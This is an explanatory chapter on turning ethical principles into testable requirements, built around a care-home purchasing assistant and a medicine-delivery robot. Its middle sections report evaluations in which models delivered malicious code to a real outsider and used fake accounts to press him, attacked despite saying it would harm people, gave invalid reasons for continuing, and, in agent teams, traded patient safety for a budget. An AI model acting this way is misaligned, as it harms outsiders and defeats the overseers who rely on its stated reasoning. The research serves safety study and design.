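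A developer's published aims for a model do not establish how the model behaves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A team can cite the Spec as a reason to expect good behaviour from the assistant, but it still needs controls for cases where the assistant behaves otherwise.

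| Requirement | What guidance to the model can add | What the outside control does |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The assistant buys urgent items first when money is short | The payment service refuses the excess |
| Confirmation | The assistant flags an odd order that is not on the list | Payment waits for the manager |
| Disclosure | The assistant answers honestly when a clerk asks who is writing | The gateway adds the sentence |
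| Log | The assistant explains why it chose a supplier | The log records what it did |
| Stop | The assistant leaves its work in a state that a person can take over | The payment service and gateway refuse its requests |

OpenAI also uses outside controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt command. An assistant that made a purchase every five seconds could make seven in that time. The purchasing requirement therefore sets a one-second limit at the payment service, however long the model takes to stop producing text.

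### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied what a model did when its outside controls were weak. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of models' hacking abilities. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had access to the open internet and AISI had disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. It had also created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code.

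Cyber Daily reported that AISI had misconfigured the task, leaving it with no apparent solution. AISI also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and said it had previously been unclear whether models needed such instructions if they had alignment training, which is meant to instil good conduct.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that belief affected its behaviour. They replayed the incident with simulated tools, so the model could not affect a real person. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work to save space. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet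 was real. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that explicitly ruled out an attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 30%. People would normally put such a prohibition in the main instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

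The explicit prohibition worked far better than the facts from which the model could have inferred it, but not well enough for a design team to rely on. Because a model's answers can differ from its conduct, asking the purchasing assistant whether it would ever exceed its budget does not show whether it will. The team has to stage the situation, for instance by running the gloves down to the last box when only £20 of the budget remains.

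Five of the six other models in the replay also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. That result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in just three models, including Mythos 5. The models also often attacked without explicit reasoning about harm, which appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

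When a model did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that let the task continue. In one, the model concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files. A reviewer who read only the explanation might accept it, which is a good reason to keep the assistant's explanations apart from the rest of the log.

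The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. In each, a model had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
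| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 gave reasons for not attacking that mostly resembled a principle. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because an attack looked difficult, so it might behave worse if an attack were easier. Likewise, a purchasing assistant that has never overspent may have had no opportunity to do so.

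The low scores of Anthropic's later models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the later models had better values or were better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's score is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

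All these results come from hacking exercises, where the assigned task is to attack something, and the researchers do not claim that the results apply to other work. An assistant that buys linen has much less reason to harm anybody. Still, a written principle and a model's agreement with it did not reliably control what the model did. This is the finding most relevant to design, and it does not depend on the model's motives. AISI's response included stronger isolation and monitoring of its tests.

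### Safety leads and written specifications in teams of agents

A model that behaves well alone may also behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. They tested five Anthropic models, used the same model for every agent in a team, and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

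In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, two goals that were incompatible by design. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

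Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, balancing misinformation against the number of views. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore does not predict a small gap on another, so a purchasing team should test the group of agents it plans to use on the work they will do.

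Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and less often discovered that it would harm patients or tried to fix it. The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows how much each remedy improved on an ordinary team in the sepsis results across the models. The last column shows the share of the gain that those three behaviours explain.

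| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

One of the programmers, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work and shared it with everyone. The specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently. It did not make agents test more or discover more harm, and the researchers infer that it made them more cautious within their own parts of the program. Combining the specification with a safety lead worked most reliably, although on the news task it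 only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Nor did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Copying a principle such as "all AI actors are responsible" into every agent's instructions may therefore not be enough to make a team of agents safe.

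The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with harmless requests and others seeking help with things such as evading sanctions. Another model scored the proposals on eight ethical dimensions chosen from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec. With Opus 4.1, a team with an independent ethics lead scored higher than a single agent, and adding a safety document raised the score further. Most other models had smaller gaps to begin with.

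The evidence for safety leads is stronger than the evidence for the proposed explanation. A model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, and on the news task the labelled behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The study covers only Anthropic's models. It also treats the single agent's choice as the target, so a team with a "better" score may simply have spent more of the hospital's money on safety. Most people would want that for sepsis, but perhaps not for every purchase.

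Suppose the care home's stock agent misreads a list and requests 100 boxes of gloves instead of 10. The price agent finds them at £4 a box, and the order agent confirms that £400 is within the limit. Both do their own jobs without catching the error. The team could appoint a fourth agent to compare every order with the home's past use, and let it block or cancel orders but not place them. The safety lead in the experiments had more power because it could repair a fault directly, so the team has to test whether blocking is enough. A tester could insert 20 tenfold errors into a month of simulated orders and count how many reach a supplier, first with the fourth agent and then without it. A named manager would still be responsible for the glove order.

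## Judging whether a design meets the principles

After the team has tested the care home's delivery robot, a reviewer has to decide whether it goes into service. The reviewer might be the home's buyer, an outside assessor or a senior engineer from another project. She probably missed the workshops where people argued over the rules, so she has to judge largely from documents how well the team turned the principles into a robot.

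### A trace table for the delivery robot

A trace table has one row for each requirement. The row links the clause or hazard behind the requirement to the test, the result and the person responsible. These three rows are for the robot that carries medicines, and the people and results in them are invented.

| Source | Requirement | Test | Result | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD 1.4(b), override | The robot stops within 1.0 second of a press, at up to 0.8 m/s and with up to 20 kg | 60 stops, timed with an external camera; all must pass | 60 of 60, slowest 0.91 seconds: **pass** | Ian Morrow, drive engineer |
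| UNESCO paragraph 127, refusal | When a resident refuses, the robot withdraws two metres within five seconds and tells a carer | 20 residents each refuse five times in their own way; 95 of 100 must succeed | 87 of 100: **fail** | Helen Dacre, interaction designer |
| BS 8611, a hazard the team identified: residents stop walking | After eight weeks, residents who can walk take at most 10% fewer steps a day | Step counts for 14 residents, before and after | 1,950 steps before, 1,860 after (down 4.6%): **pass** | Joan Pell, product manager |

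The robot fails on refusals, missing 13 of 100, and 11 of those 13 came from three residents who speak very quietly. It missed 73% of their refusals (11 of 15) and about 2% of everyone else's (2 of 85). Lowering the pass mark to 85 would let the robot pass, but it would still miss most of these three residents' refusals.

Even the original pass mark is too low, because a robot that never recognised one particular resident's refusals would miss only 5 in 100 and still pass. The team should also require the robot to recognise at least four of each resident's five refusals. Until then the reviewer should reject the robot, however good its brakes are, because stopping quickly doesn't help a resident who can't send it away. She could accept a large "no" button as a remedy once the same 20 residents have tried it.

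The last column needs a person's name rather than a department's, so that someone can explain a year later why the limit was five seconds. Rows that come from law need the same columns, but the reviewer cannot accept a failure in them. Based on the row on walking, the manufacturer can say that it used BS 8611, but not that the robot complies with it.

More columns can help. Silva Junior and colleagues' template for value-based goals also has fields for the value a goal adds, the event that triggers the goal, and a plain-language description beside the formal one. A nurse can check the plain description, and an engineer can check that the formal one matches it.

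### Signs of a poor translation

| Sign | How it shows in the table | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A principle with no requirement | A clause has an empty cell beside it, or does not appear at all | Nothing on energy use or materials |
| A requirement with no test | The test cell is blank or holds only the name of a meeting | "The robot treats residents with dignity": "see design review" |
| A test easier than the principle | A robot that plainly breaches the clause would pass | Young engineers refuse the robot in loud, clear voices |
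| A trade-off with no recorded reason | A figure changes between versions, or two rows conflict, without a note | The robot now keeps video for 60 days instead of 14 |
| Affected people not consulted | No resident, relative or carer helped to write, test or approve any row | The first visit to a care home comes after the design is final |

Missing clauses are the hardest of these problems for a reviewer to notice. To find them, she can ask the team to list the clauses it set aside, with a reason for each, and check that list and the list of clauses it used against the original texts.

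An assessor can find tests that are too easy by imagining the worst robot that would still pass. She should be just as suspicious of software metrics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model. If the team records the date it chose each pass mark, the assessor can check whether it did so before seeing the result.

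A team may record a bad reason for a trade-off. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethical constraints, such as safety and certification, from "soft" values, such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, which a team may trade within limits. The distinction is convenient for engineers, but UNESCO treats privacy as a right, so calling it a soft value would not justify the extra 46 days of video. The reviewer should also check who agreed to the trade-off. In the body-sensor project described earlier, a trace table would have shown that no patient helped to settle the conflict over consent.

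Consultation often comes too late to affect the design. Deng and colleagues found that companies mostly hear from users through researchers and after the main features are complete. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which the people affected help make design decisions instead of just giving opinions on them. For the refusal row, that could mean letting residents decide what counts as a refusal before anyone writes the speech software.

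### Whether ethics documents change what designers do

A trace table is of little use if the team would have built the same robot without the principles. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, affected decisions.

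Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any situation, for students or professionals.

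One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. By the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had the code would have written such software, as would 21 of the 56 who did not. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have done so, a significant difference from the other students. Knowing what happened to Volkswagen may have influenced them more than a code did, although students who follow such news may also differ in other ways.

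The experiment does not prove that codes are useless. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed an effect on one answer in ten. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, and the participants reported intentions, not conduct.

The review by Deng and colleagues shows how practice has changed since then. It covers 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. Participants in the early studies had often never heard of the tools that researchers showed them, while many in recent studies already used such tools at work. Testing for unfair results has become routine in some companies, and documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets. Some practitioners said a Google guidebook had shown them risks to customers that they had overlooked.

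However, more than 100 of the 161 papers found guidance and tools too abstract for daily work, and more than 120 reported that companies gave responsible AI less priority than other development. Practitioners worried that the work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners say they do, but much weaker evidence that a guideline changed a product. A smaller study, *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), also concluded that companies do not do enough to put ethical guidelines into practice. It drew on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners.

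For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) conducted interviews and also sat in on meetings at one technology organisation. Its governance team had written templates, workflows and training for responsible AI (RAI), but most data scientists ignored them. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its assessment templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. A reviewer could spot this kind of late paperwork in a trace table if all the requirements date from the week before the review.

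Nahar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in the subject. Some read vivid stories, written by a language model, about harm from systems like their own. In one story, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the one employee who depends on it gets trapped inside. Readers of the vivid stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as readers of ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm. This fits the Volkswagen result, though finding more harms in an exercise may not lead to a safer product.

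Lack of interest in ethics only partly explains the gap between principles and practice. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field that people often enter for ethical reasons. They argue that even committed people may disagree, because their profession and institution affect which concerns they recognise and can act on. Some concerns reach the finished system, while others are narrowed, postponed or dropped.

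Ethical concerns can go unnoticed in design choices that look purely technical. Some systems treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. The choice of features therefore helps determine whom the police investigate. Similarly, an engineer who sets how loud a voice must be before the delivery robot's software responds is also deciding whose refusals the robot will act on.

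None of these studies measures how the OECD principles, the UNESCO recommendation or BS 8611 affect a finished product. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) notes that evidence on how organisations interpret and apply OECD and UNESCO guidelines is still limited. A reviewer should therefore give no credit for a statement that the team "followed the OECD principles" and instead look for a decision the team would have made differently without them.

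### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology at Oxford, offers an explanation for these weak effects in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many sets of AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt argues that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

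- **Shared aims and duties.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies' principal duties are to their shareholders, and no one has the position of the patient.
- **A professional history.** Medicine revised its standards after particular abuses, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the effects of their decisions.
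- **Proven methods.** Ethics committees, precedents and professional boards turn medical principles into everyday practice. Methods for building values into technology had mostly stayed in universities.
- **Enforcement.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. The ACM can expel a member, who can then go on writing software.

Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals also face financial pressure and that principles have not fully succeeded in medicine, but he argues that regulation and professional duties limit the effect of that pressure. He cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation made it part of its culture and enforced it.

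For a trace table, the most important part of his argument is that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the requirements people derive from it, so each step needs its own justification. The reviewer can agree, as nearly everyone does, that residents should be able to refuse a robot, and still question each of the figures: five seconds, two metres and 95 successes in 100.

### The reply from people who build tools

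Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) argue in *From What to How* that people who consider ethical design impossible confuse how things are with how they could be. This does not quite answer Mittelstadt, who claims only that principles are not enough. Morley and colleagues' more practical answer is to give developers tools, which can also help a company show a regulator what it has done.

In their own review, they examined 425 sources and sorted the tools by ethical principle and stage of development. Most of the effort had gone into explaining a model's outputs after the fact, and few tools dealt with a system's effects on individuals or society once it was in use. The vast majority of the tools came with little guidance on how to use them. Hardly anyone had tried them in real projects, so their effect was unknown.

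By 2025 more tools were available, but their coverage was still uneven. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 226 tools and found that most were for designers and developers working with data and models. Few were for managers, users or affected communities, or for the early decision about whether a system is worth building. Only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, even when hypothetical case studies were counted as evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that untested tools can create a false sense of assurance.

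As Deng and colleagues found, the biggest change since 2019 is in the use of the tools, not in proof that they work. Promising exceptions include some newer tools that researchers developed with the people who will use them. One is an impact assessment template designed with developers and compliance specialists, who found it practical.

Calinescu and colleagues, among others, offer the strongest reply to Mittelstadt. They accept that general principles give little guidance on how to apply them, and their process for writing, checking and verifying rules is meant to provide the missing steps. They also expect each application to expose gaps in the principles, which their publishers can then fix. Standards such as IEEE 7001 add levels that an outsider can assess.

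This goes a long way towards supplying methods, though they are not yet proven. It does much less to establish duties and enforce them. The software can report that the robot ignores quiet residents, but it can't stop a sales director from shipping the robot. Laws now fill part of that gap, and Mittelstadt would go further by licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

A care home can use some of medicine's advantages because its nurses, unlike anyone at the manufacturer, already owe a duty to the residents and can lose their registration. The purchase contract could require a named nurse to sign the refusal row before the robot enters service, and let the home return the robot if the nurse will not sign.

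### When the rules are good enough

No set of rules covers every case, so a reviewer who waits for a complete set will never approve a design. The stopping point suggested earlier, when new participants raise no new serious concerns, applies to a single rule. The reviewer needs a broader criterion for the whole robot, and a supervised trial can help.

Suppose carers accompany the robot on 1,000 deliveries and note every situation its rules do not cover. They record 14 kinds, six of which occur only once. The chance that the next delivery brings a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of deliveries, here 6 in 1,000. At 60 deliveries a day, the carers should expect a new kind about every three days. The statistician I. J. Good published this method of estimation in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

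Whether that is good enough depends on how the robot responds to each surprise. One surprise every three days is a nuisance if the robot stops clear of doorways, keeps the drawer locked and calls a carer, but could be dangerous if it applies whichever rule seems closest. The estimate also ignores severity and holds only if future weeks resemble the trial. A trial in June, for example, would not show what happens when half the staff have flu in January.

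The team could therefore set this criterion before the trial:

Every clause has either a row with a passed test or a recorded reason for leaving it out. The rule checkers find no conflicts, and none of the listed harms can occur while the robot obeys its rules. At most two kinds of uncovered situation occur exactly once in 1,000 supervised deliveries. The robot stops safely and calls a carer in all 50 staged situations that no rule covers.

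Two such kinds in 1,000 deliveries would mean a new kind about every eight days. The team can dispute these figures, but it must do so before it knows whether the robot will pass.

Approval should also have an end date. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a user's preferences and the details of a setting may not be known until the agent is in use. The reviewer could approve the robot for one year in one building, and ask to see it again sooner if the manufacturer changes the speech software.

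### Cancelling the project

If the team cannot repair a failed row, cancelling the project is a legitimate result, as Calinescu and colleagues argue. In the refusal row, if the button does not work for the three quiet residents, carers can take them their medicines and keep the robot out of their rooms. That exception is reasonable for three people, but the next home may have 15 like them, and a growing number of exceptions could eventually lead the team to cancel.

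As exceptions accumulate, they eventually cancel the benefit. Suppose each delivery saves a carer three minutes, while charging, loading and rescuing the robot takes 100 minutes a day. At 60 deliveries a day, the home gains 80 minutes. At 33, it loses a minute, and the residents live with a camera and a 60-kilogram machine with no benefit. The robot would then no longer meet one of the requirements that Morley and colleagues list, which is that a system should have a clear purpose linked to a clear benefit, so that nobody builds it for its own sake.

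Companies find it hard to cancel a project late. Deng and colleagues report that managers often resist responsible AI work when it costs money or delays a launch, and cancelling prevents the launch altogether. The team should therefore write down its grounds for cancelling when the project begins, such as fewer than 40 deliveries a day or a failed refusal test after two redesigns, and name someone outside the sales department who can enforce them. If the project is cancelled, the manufacturer should keep the trace table so that the next team can plan for the quiet residents from the start instead of discovering them in the last month of testing.
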